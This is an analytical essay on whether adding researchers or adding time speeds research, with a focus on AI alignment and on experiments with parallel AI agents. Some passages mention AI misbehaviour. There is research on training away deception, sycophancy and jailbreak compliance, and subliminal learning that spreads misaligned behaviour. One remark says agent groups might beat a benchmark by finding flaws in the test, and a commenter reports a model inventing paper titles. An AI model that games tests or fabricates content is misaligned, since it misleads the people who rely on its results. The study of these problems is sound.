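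If only one project in each race was needed, about 2.5 percent of the finished projects were unnecessary. In Price's model, doubling the number of teams would then produce nearly twice as many structures. This estimate is too optimistic, because Hill and Stein looked only for races in which both teams had nearly finished, and could not count teams that gave up halfway through a project after seeing a rival's paper. In a 1974 survey by Warren Hagstrom, which they cite, nearly two-thirds of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers.

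The losers of late races did better than they had feared, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers, or about 44 percent of the pair's total. Dasgupta and Maskin's model of research portfolios gives the winning team the whole reward, which overstates the stakes in structural biology. Structural biologists also overestimate the risk of losing. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a 27 percent chance that a rival would beat them after they had submitted a paper, while the database implied 3 percent. Researchers who overestimate this risk may rush their work or avoid useful problems that many others are working on.

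Teams that lost earlier in a project often changed it. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit their results than teams that lost at the end, and used the time to add more structures and study what the protein does. They were also more likely to use the winner's structure to solve their own. Part of what started as duplication became follow-up work, so the second project was not all waste.

### Wasteful repetition and useful replication

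A second attempt at the same result is useful if it can reveal a mistake. If one in ten published results is wrong and an independent repeat exposes 80 percent of the wrong ones, repeating everything reduces the proportion of errors among the surviving results from 10 percent to about 2 percent. A field that needs to rely on each result, as a safety case does, might gain more from these repeats than from the same number of new results. Mathematical proofs have less need of repeats, since checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it again.

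Hill and Stein (2025) show in *Race to the Bottom* how competition can create repetition that a field would not otherwise need. They ranked structures by how many citations biologists could have expected before starting work on them. Structures at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality scores measure how well a structure fits the experimental data, so they reflect the science more directly than citations do.

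To test whether important structures were lower in quality simply because they were harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups that were tasked with depositing a wide range of structures and cared less about publishing first. The quality gap between important and unimportant structures was smaller for these groups, as one would expect if competition caused part of it. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who imagined more competition also said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

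Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, enough to pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 repeats at an estimated $120,000 per structure. Letting the first team take longer would have cost less. More competition in this field produced a first structure a few months earlier but made a good one more expensive. The same could happen if alignment researchers race to publish an evaluation method, and they might not have an objective score to show that the first version was poor.

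### Adding people to a team

The best-known warning about adding staff comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He admitted that this claim, now known as Brooks's law, was a great oversimplification.

Training is part of the explanation. Newcomers cannot do useful work until experienced members teach them how the project works, which takes those members away from their own work. Suppose that each newcomer produces nothing for three months and takes up half of one experienced person's time during those months. Training each newcomer then takes 1.5 person-months of experienced people's time. Five newcomers who join ten months before the deadline add a net 27.5 person-months of work. If they join four months before it, the project loses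 2.5 person-months. They break even if they join four and a half months before it.

With these figures, Brooks's law holds only when little time remains. The same calculation applies to a field with a deadline. If a new alignment researcher needs two years of training and half of a mentor's time throughout, the field sees no net gain for the first three years. Extra time would make such recruits more valuable, and would itself be more valuable if they had arrived earlier, so time and recruits are partly complements.

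The other part is communication. A team of N people has N(N−1)/2 possible links between pairs, which is 45 for ten people, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose each link takes 1 percent of the working time of both people. Ten people then get as much done as 9.1 people who never need to talk, twenty as much as 16.2, and fifty as much as 25.5. Beyond about fifty, each added person reduces the team's total output, and a hundred people get no more done than one person working alone.

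Few organisations let everyone talk to everyone. If the hundred people form ten groups of ten, and only the ten leaders communicate between groups, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. This works if the groups' tasks are fairly separate, but when a discovery in one group changes what all the others should be doing, they need links that this structure removes. Brooks's formula therefore gives the maximum number of links a project could need, and the actual number depends on how well the work is divided.

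Researchers can count both the contributors to open-source software and their output, but studies disagree on whether people produce more or less in larger teams. Didier Sornette and two colleagues studied 164 projects in 2014 and found that output rose with the number of active contributors to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the contributors would multiply output by about 2.5. In 2016, Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that developers in larger teams each produced less. They linked this to the growing need for coordination.

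Sornette's group measured productivity by counting the separate changes that contributors submitted in short periods, while Scholtes's group measured how much of the code had changed. As with the chess data, cause and effect can also run both ways, since an exciting period attracts more contributors and makes each of them more active. This would raise Sornette's exponent even if newcomers helped nobody. The two groups later debated the matter but did not settle it.

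Neither result is a direct test of Brooks's law, since most of these projects had no fixed deadline and volunteers could learn from the public code at their own pace. Both are based on counts of changes to software, and a large change may add little that users want. They don't show whether a project with twice the contributors reached a given stage in half the time.

Team size may affect what kind of work scientists do. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Small teams more often produced work that scored as disruptive, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The pattern remained when they compared the same person's work in teams of different sizes, so differences in who chooses small teams don't fully explain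 it.

Wu and his co-authors used the disruption measure that Chu and Evans later applied to fields, so their study has the same weakness concerning longer reference lists. Teams also choose their size to suit the project. A large experiment that tests an existing theory may take forty people to run, and they couldn't do it as ten separate teams of four. The finding supports spreading new researchers among small teams when a field lacks ideas, and gathering them into large teams when it has a promising idea that takes a lot of work to develop. The finding doesn't show that a small team reaches a result sooner.

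### University departments and whole countries

Some economists have compared research organisations of different sizes without following any of them as they grew. They wanted to know how output changes when an organisation has proportionally more of everything, including staff and equipment. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) collects eight such studies and finds that the results differ between universities and countries.

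Economics departments in Britain had constant returns to scale, meaning a department with twice the resources produced about twice as much. Returns at Dutch universities varied with their specialities. Studies that also included teaching found roughly constant returns in Australia and England, and decreasing returns on average in the United States. Countries seemed to benefit more from size. One study of national research found increasing returns in more than two-thirds of its sample, and another, limited to economics, found increasing returns everywhere except in the United States.

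AI Impacts suggests that many universities may be too large while countries have too few of them. Larger universities have more bureaucracy, but a country can grow by opening another institution, and researchers in different institutions can still use one another's results. That would favour adding teams over enlarging them. The exception for American economics fits the idea that increasing returns stop at some size, since the United States has by far the most economists, but one country is very little evidence. The national data also include research at companies and elsewhere outside universities, so the two sets of studies don't compare the same activities.

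Most of these results come from a method that compares each organisation with the most efficient ones in the sample, so at least one always counts as fully efficient. The method also makes it hard to tell real differences from chance, and its results can change with the choice of inputs and outputs. AI Impacts, which last updated its conclusions in 2017, calls them preliminary and its literature search incomplete.

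These studies also find better returns than the estimates of λ imply. One reason is that equipment doubles along with people in these studies. Another is that they count papers, citations and patents, so two papers on the same discovery count twice. Journals published about 85 percent of the losing projects that Hill and Stein found. If a country doubled its structural biologists and each new team repeated an existing team's project, it could publish about 85 percent more papers without determining any new protein structures.

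## What the alignment field's own record shows

The alignment field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers. He counted again in 2025 and found about 600. This growth is not a clean test of whether adding researchers speeds up alignment research, because the counts are rough and much else changed in those years.

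### Counting the researchers

McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, estimated how many people at each worked on technical safety, and added up the estimates. His first count drew on staff pages, answers from employees, LinkedIn, and bylines on papers and forum posts. He arrived at 277 people, with a range of 99 to 558. He changed some entries a lot after readers challenged them, cutting his figure for MIRI, for example, from 15 to 10.

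The 2025 list has 68 active organisations with 620 people. Apart Research is on it twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The 2022 count of 277 people included about 80 who worked outside the listed organisations, many of them independently, and the 2025 list has no such category. Without those 80, the increase is closer to threefold than twofold.

The second count is probably too low. It leaves out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and one reader thought dozens of groups were missing. It includes 15 people at OpenAI, while Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 17 under "some names", though some may not work on safety full-time. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models' behaviour through ordinary training. Adding all of them would nearly double McAleese's total.

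He fitted growth rates of 21 percent a year for people and 24 percent for organisations. These estimates rest largely on founding dates, because he lacked headcounts for every year. Still, the field seems to have grown mainly by adding teams. More than half of the active organisations on the 2025 list have five people or fewer, and new teams are more likely than new staff in old teams to start a new research path.

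For 2026, there are better figures on people trying to enter the field than on people working in it. Extending the 21 percent trend by a year gives a projection of about 750 technical researchers. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of full-time researchers McAleese counted the year before. Most fellows therefore won't find research jobs unless the field grows much faster than it has.

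### Whether output kept pace

McAleese expected output to grow in proportion to headcount. He used Lotka's law, an old rule about how unevenly scientists publish:

number of people with X publications = C / X^n

C is the number of people with one publication. An n of 2.3 fitted posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. With about 80 people publishing one post in six months, the rule gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. With n fixed, doubling C doubles each of these numbers and so the total. But McAleese assumed that a larger field would have the same mix of prolific and occasional authors, so the calculation can't test whether it would. He also warned that more posts need not mean faster progress.

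Another measure is the number of links in Arb Research's yearly review, which rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, according to *Methodology*, a page that accompanies the 2025 edition. At 21 percent a year, headcount would have grown by less than half over those two years, so links per person nearly tripled. Much of that increase comes from extra effort by the reviewers, who spent about an hour on each entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours a year later. They say that they looked harder and that the field grew, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

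The 2025 edition also estimates how many people work on each research agenda (a group of projects with similar methods or aims). The table shows some of these estimates next to the number of papers and posts the edition lists for each agenda.

| Agenda | Full-time researchers | Outputs listed | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 | 0.4–0.9 |
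| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 | 18 | 0.4–1.8 |
| Extracting what a model knows but does not say | 20–40 | 9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The smallest agenda has the most outputs per person. At face value, going from 3 people to about 75 multiplies output by seven, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6. That figure deserves little weight, because a reviewer with two hours can find nearly everything written by three people but not by a hundred. Some papers also appear under several agendas. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that a language model had apparently invented three of the titles listed for one group, although the links beside them were correct.

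Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor measure of progress on alignment. A paper on a method counts the same whether or not the method works. Companies publish much of their safety work in the long documents that accompany each model, or keep it private. Arb Research admits that it mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about, so it tends to miss the early conceptual work that Soares thought slowest. Fellows need something to show employers after about three months. One researcher recalls spending a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking. He produced a few blog posts, and believes the time helped him think more deeply about safety afterwards.

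### Sparse autoencoders

One line of work shows more about stacking than the totals do. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which has long been a problem for interpretability researchers. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons that it shares with other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this. It takes the model's internal activity at one point, rewrites it as a much longer list of "features", and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Training minimises

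reconstruction error + α × total feature activity

The second term pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active at once. If the method works, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or DNA sequences. With a larger α, fewer features are active for each input, but the reconstruction is less accurate.

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues published early results on artificial data in December 2022. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others reported readable features in small language models that anyone could download. About three weeks later, a team at Anthropic reported a similar result for its own one-layer model, splitting 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

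The two teams had duplicated each other's work in the way Price described. Either paper alone would have shown that the method was promising. But because the teams used different models, their agreement also showed that the result did not depend on one team's setup. Both teams learned this sooner than if one had waited to repeat the other's work.

Other groups quickly built on these results. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on its open Gemma models and released them for free, which spared small teams the most expensive step. Some later work combined ideas from several groups. Anthropic devised a variant called a crosscoder, which compares two versions of a model, for instance before and after chat training. An outside team reproduced it on open models.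 Julian Minder and colleagues then found that the training method could make a feature look unique to the chat version when it was not, and they reduced this error by using a training rule that another group had developed for ordinary autoencoders.

One team would have taken much longer to invent the variant, reproduce it, find the fault and discover a remedy. Each step depended on the last, but different people could pick up each one within months because the code and models were public and a new idea took days or weeks to try.

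The work also revealed problems with the method. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30 percent of their features in one large case. This is a problem if the features are supposed to be the model's real concepts. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a much simpler tool was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* now has a separate entry for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers use light tools on specific safety problems and no longer try to understand the whole network.

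Many researchers working on sparse coding found many of its limits in about 18 months, which would probably have taken a handful of people years. Arb Research still lists 44 outputs on sparse coding for the year to November 2025, most of which came after a leading team had lowered its expectations. Some of these papers improve the method or test it, and Anthropic used a related technique to trace how a model reaches an answer. Others may be examples of the crowding that Chu and Evans describe, where newcomers join a topic because everyone knows it. The researchers also did not settle what the right unit of a model's thought is, which may be one of the conceptual questions that adding researchers does not speed up.

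Duplication also occurs in smaller agendas. Arb Research lists four papers on a technique for keeping bad behaviour from spreading, in which developers ask the model for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave unasked. Two of the four, by different teams, share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The teams tested different settings, so the second paper was still useful.

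### An agenda with three people

The learning-theoretic agenda, led by Vanessa Kosoy, has grown very differently. Its goal is a mathematical theory of agents that would define exactly what it means for an AI system to be aligned with a person. One obstacle is that standard theory assumes an agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the world, but the world is more complicated than any agent in it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set. This makes it possible to prove things about the agent's performance even when the agent can describe only some regularities of the world.

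Arb Research lists three full-time researchers on this agenda and six outputs for the year. Appel and Kosoy wrote one together, and Kosoy wrote another alone. Marcus Ogren wrote one that extends the theory, and Brittany Gelb wrote an introduction that explains the motivation for it. So other people do contribute, but far fewer than the groups that worked in succession on autoencoders.

The record doesn't show that theory can't absorb more people, since nobody has tried putting fifty people on infra-Bayesianism. The group working on it could be small even if the work can be divided among more people. A newcomer has to learn a lot of unfamiliar mathematics before contributing anything, and can't test an idea on a model in an afternoon. Other researchers may also have judged the agenda unpromising. Lack of money seems a weaker explanation, since four funders support the agenda, including UK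 AISI.

### Research leads and mentors

Ryan Kidd helps to run MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), he argued that the supply of research leads is the main limit on how much alignment research can run in parallel. A lead can set and direct a line of research, while a contributor carries out part of one. Kidd wrote that "research contributors are a serial bottleneck; leads are a parallel bottleneck", meaning that contributors speed up an existing line of work and leads make it possible to start another.

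He thought leads matter more in alignment than in most sciences because alignment researchers so rarely find out whether they were right. An engineer without good direction may spend a year on something that doesn't reduce the risk, or that helps AI companies build more capable systems. Engineers are also easier to train, since any competent tutor can teach a machine learning course. As evidence, Kidd pointed out that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train enough research managers, and that MIRI, after a long hiring freeze, had hired five people as soon as one suitable lead joined. These are only two cases, and money or a change of plan could have contributed to either.

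Employers have since said similar things. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up supervision they couldn't spare. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, because the job requires management experience, interpersonal skills and some knowledge of the research.

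Alignment research has no shortage of applicants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort (MATS, 2026), and the program's acceptance rate fell from a third in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), so few mentors take more than one or two fellows.

An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter for the choice between people and time. If each lead can direct five contributors, and one contributor in twenty becomes a lead each year, then 100 leads direct 500 contributors, who supply 25 new leads a year. The field can grow by 25 percent a year, however many people apply, so it roughly doubles in three years and grows nearly fourfold in six. The number of leads limits useful headcount, as Trammell's ceiling does, but this limit rises as people gain experience.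 More time raises it, and so does anything that turns contributors into leads faster.

Some evidence suggests that mentoring does this. Anthropic describes a project on "subliminal learning" by fellows it mentors, in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour also spread this way, even after careful filtering, but only when the two models started from the same base. Kidd also notes that MATS fellows have usefully criticised their own mentors' agendas, including infra-Bayesianism. Soares hoped that a new generation would do something like this, though he expected it to take much longer than a fellowship.

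The case for a mentor shortage has weak points. Much of the public evidence comes from Kidd and MATS, which exists to train researchers. Kidd acknowledges this conflict of interest in *AI safety undervalues founders*, which argues for more training programmes and more people to start organisations. He reports that applications from would-be mentors are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, applications from fellows by 1.8, and the number of researchers deployed by only 1.25. If mentors were simply scarce, mentor applications should not be growing fastest. Kidd concludes that there are too few programmes to use these mentors. But MATS accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants for winter 2026, so it may not trust many of them to direct research.

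Employers mostly ask for contributors rather than leads. MATS sorts researchers into "iterators", who run experiments on an existing agenda, "connectors", who create new agendas, and "amplifiers", who manage and support others. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* draws on 31 interviews that MATS held in 2024. MATS reports that the safety teams of large AI companies, organisations with fewer than ten people and independent researchers all wanted iterators most. Only organisations with 10 to 30 people put amplifiers first, which fits the idea that management becomes the limit once a team outgrows its founder. Many of those interviewed wanted something like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

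One person who hires from the same pool thinks the typical MATS fellow has become worse with each recent cohort, and claims that half the fellows can hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputes this, saying that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test have risen. Both could be partly right if the programme now selects people who are better at experiments and less interested in strategy. The field would then gain contributors but few research leads.

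### Computing power and access to models

If alignment researchers mainly lack computing power, extra mentors will not help much. MATS (2026) offered each autumn fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks, the computing budget is roughly $18,000 per fellow, or about $2.2 million for 120 fellows. If a funder doubled the number of fellows without raising the total computing budget, each fellow would have half as much to spend on computing.

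Outside researchers also lack access to commercial models. Only Anthropic could train autoencoders on its commercial models, and only OpenAI could do so on GPT-4, while outsiders worked on smaller open models. Teichman's interviewees said that outsiders can't study how to fit safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Some large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules kept them from hiring.

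Computing power can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agendas that need the least of it are among the smallest. The learning-theoretic agenda needs hardly any, and Arb Research estimates that only 5 to 10 people work on the related theory that UK AISI studies. Something else keeps these agendas small, perhaps a shortage of leads, the difficulty of the mathematics, or doubts about where the work will go. In experimental work inside a company, researchers usually get a mentor, a computing budget, and a model to study all at once, so when an Anthropic fellow does well, it is hard to tell which of the three made the difference.

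### A doubling with everything else changing

No one has observed the alignment field's headcount double while all else stayed equal. When it doubled between 2022 and 2025, researchers also got far more capable models to study, AI tools that wrote much of their code, and new government institutes to work for. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also made it much easier to raise money for alignment research. And because the doubling took three years, any progress the field made in that period could be due to more time or more people.

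The training programmes could provide a cleaner comparison. MATS rejects many applicants who are nearly as good as those it accepts. Myers compared scientists who narrowly won or lost a grant, and a similar comparison of these two groups a few years later would show how mentoring affects careers. It wouldn't show what the field gained, because an accepted fellow may take a job that a rejected applicant would have done equally well.

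## AI agents as added researchers

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, using tools such as web search and a computer where it can write and run code. Anyone with enough computing power can start ten or a thousand copies of an agent, give them the same problem and stop them after any number of hours. Experimenters can therefore vary headcount and time separately, which nobody has done with human alignment researchers. Every copy also starts with the same abilities, so adding copies doesn't make the group less experienced.

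### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that resembles people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

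*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, sent it to a separate evaluator and posted the result on a forum that all five could read. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers.

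A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap across the ten failures. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and his co-authors also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each person had at most eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen's team therefore don't treat this as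 a direct comparison, and they add that the 28 people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. The result is better evidence of the value of repeated feedback than of whose ideas are better.

Neither team varied the number of agents. Chen's team ran two longer searches, in which twelve agents worked for seven days to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model. In one, the best score rose from 17.1 at the end of the first day to 21.6 on the last. In the other, it rose from 20.2 to 38.7 by the third day, but the agents submitted 112 more models over the remaining 80 hours without improving on it. Extra time helped, but much less towards the end. Because both searches used twelve agents, they don't show whether extra agents would have helped more.

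### Experiments that vary agents and hours

No published experiment seems to vary the number of agents and the running time separately on an alignment problem. The closest evidence comes from machine learning and software, where a program can score every attempt.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran groups of one, two, four and eight agents on 30 past data-science competitions. Each agent had its own processor. The agents shared a pool of earlier solutions and changed or combined the better ones. The table gives the average rank the agents would have achieved against the human entrants, where 100 is first place.

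| Group | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents, no shared pool | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents working for 3 hours scored slightly higher than one agent working for 24 hours, the same number of agent-hours (59.9 against 56.8). The advantage grew to 7.5 points at 144 agent-hours. On these tasks, a small group benefited more from extra agents than from extra time.

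In the research equation, two groups that reach the same level have the same N^λ·T. Four agents reached in 3 hours what one agent reached in 24, so 4^λ must be 8, which gives a λ of 1.5. Eight agents scored 0.6 points higher than four after 24 hours and 0.5 points lower after 72, which implies a λ near zero. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so both estimates of λ are rough, but the gain from extra agents clearly shrinks as the group grows. Giving four agents 72 hours instead of 24 added 5.3 points.

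Hambardzumyan's team fitted a formula to these results:

score = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1)

Here t is the running time in hours, N is the number of agents, and α, β and γ are constants. Agents and hours enter the formula in the same way, so doubling whichever of βN and γt is smaller raises the score more. With the fitted values, doubling the agents helps more than doubling the hours once a run lasts more than about 1.8 hours per agent, or 15 hours for a group of eight. For a newer model the threshold is about ten hours per agent, if β stays the same. The formula probably overestimates the benefit of large groups, since it predicts a gain of about 4 points from going from four agents to eight in a 24-hour run.

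*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of adding time and adding agents, on a task of classifying the points of a network. A single agent's average score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared their findings for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one. Doubling the number of agents therefore raised the score nearly eight times as much as doubling the time, though Wang's team tested this on only one task.

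These results favour adding researchers much more than the economic estimates of λ do, partly because the agents use time poorly. The research equation assumes that a group works as well in its last hour as in its first, apart from the problem getting harder. An agent in a long session often keeps adjusting an idea that has stopped improving, while a second agent may start from a better one. Human researchers can get stuck too, but they learn a subject over years in a way that these agents don't over 12 hours. If later agents learn better from long experience, extra time could become more valuable relative to extra agents.

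*AIRA2* also shows how much the benefit of extra agents depends on sharing. Eight agents without the shared pool did well early on but ended at 65.2, close to the single agent's 63.5. Each agent also started afresh after every attempt and could not build on its own earlier work, so the lack of communication may not explain the whole result.

### Group size and communication

Wang's team then compared ways of organising 100 agents on twelve tasks, from formal proofs to faster code for graphics processors. When agents worked alone, adding more of them soon helped little. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement in the best score that 100 agents did. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum, did better than 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks.

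A simple formula explains much of this. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

expected best = μ + σ·a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten attempts and only 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raised the average by more than the agents lost by making fewer independent attempts.

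Wang and his co-authors tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks, and it did worse than ten teams of ten or one team of 64. They attribute this to copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves a big team with one approach. However, they ran each of the largest teams only one to five times, and the forum's index showed those teams only new and unread posts, which may have made the work harder to coordinate.

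A different system benefited from far more agents. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that. Reproducing an existing program may be easier to divide than research, because the finished product is already known and has many separate features.

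How the agents are organised also matters. Wang's team found that agents who could communicate only through a manager agent did worse than agents working independently, because they had to wait for the manager. But *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that giving agents specialised roles as well as shared experience produced faster code than sharing experience alone in all seven comparisons. The two results are compatible if dividing up the work helps but sending all communication through one agent doesn't.

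### Duplication and loss of variety

Copies of one model tend to have the same first ideas. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents looked for better ways to train a language model after its initial training. Within an hour, all four were using the same public dataset of worked reasoning. But they later cooperated productively, and every new record after hour 21 combined training by several agents.

Chen and his co-authors saw the same narrowing on alignment problems. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from. At first, the proposals were as varied as an even split among 3.7 of the eight known families of method, compared with 2.8 when the agents shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, the figure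 was about 1.3 in both cases, and the varied ideas had not produced a better result.

In the earlier study, assigning directions helped Wen's team. Nine agents with different starting directions improved faster and reached a higher score than nine that chose their own, most of which soon converged on a few approaches. Wen's team kept the directions vague and let the agents work out the details. Progress was much slower when the team had Claude write specific ideas in advance. Chen's team used specific human proposals, which may be why the proposals didn't help, though the two studies also used different problems and models.

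These findings complicate the idea that research leads are the bottleneck. Agents did about as well in 30 runs where they started from a human researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own. On problems with a clear score and a large literature, a person adds little by supplying a specific idea but may still add a lot by keeping the search broad.

Exploring more widely isn't always worth the effort. Across the ten failures, Chen's team found no relation between how widely the agents explored and how well they did. Sharing seemed to help. Agents on the sycophancy problem closed 23.3 percent of the gap when they had the forum and 17.1 percent when they didn't. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gain from the forum.

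Agents can also get stuck together. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks, by 21 percent on one task, but that their progress then slowed even when they communicated. On one task, the parallel agents' average best score improved by only 1.2 percent over the second half of the run. On at least one task, a team made to discard its working sessions finished 15 percent ahead of ordinary parallel agents. Discarding sessions resembles Soares's hope that a new generation would see past its teachers' ideas, except that an agent can start afresh in seconds.

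Trammell thinks a group of today's agents is much less varied than an equally large group of people, because copies of a model share its biases. He suggests quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He expects that developers could eventually make teams of agents more varied than human teams by training the copies differently.

### The experiment Trammell proposes

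Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents one well-defined problem and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Experimenters could see at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or spend their effort coordinating. They could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see whether that size increases.

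He wants to separate the diminishing returns to working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, two effects that are mixed together in historical data. Comparing groups over a fixed period may not be enough to do this. A group of 100 agents that works as efficiently as possible will use up the easy improvements early in the week and spend the rest of it on hard ones, so its total will be less than 100 times that of one agent even if λ is 1. Recording how long each group takes to reach the same level would also help. If ten times as many agents reach it in a quarter of the time, λ over that range is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6, however hard the later improvements are.

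Existing papers cover parts of this experiment. *Agensh* uses large populations and a fixed period, and *AIRA2* varies both the number of agents and the hours. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* includes nanochat-autoresearch, a task close to Trammell's example, on which four parallel agents did no better than one. None of these experiments tests many population sizes on a research problem with enough repeats to separate the effect of size from luck.

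Someone could also run this experiment for alignment, since Anthropic has released the software that Chen's team used. At their figure of roughly $4 per agent-hour, 100 agents working for 48 hours would cost about $19,000, not counting the processors that train the models. The experimenters would need to score the final methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Otherwise, a larger group might score higher only because it was better at finding flaws in the test.

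### A company with one week

Experiments with a few agents over a few days can't show what hundreds of thousands would do over months, so forecasters rely on judgment. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary AI companies that have the same total computing power but differ in their staff and in how much time that staff has.

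| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median at a leading company | a mix, including some of the best | all at the level of the world's best 100 |
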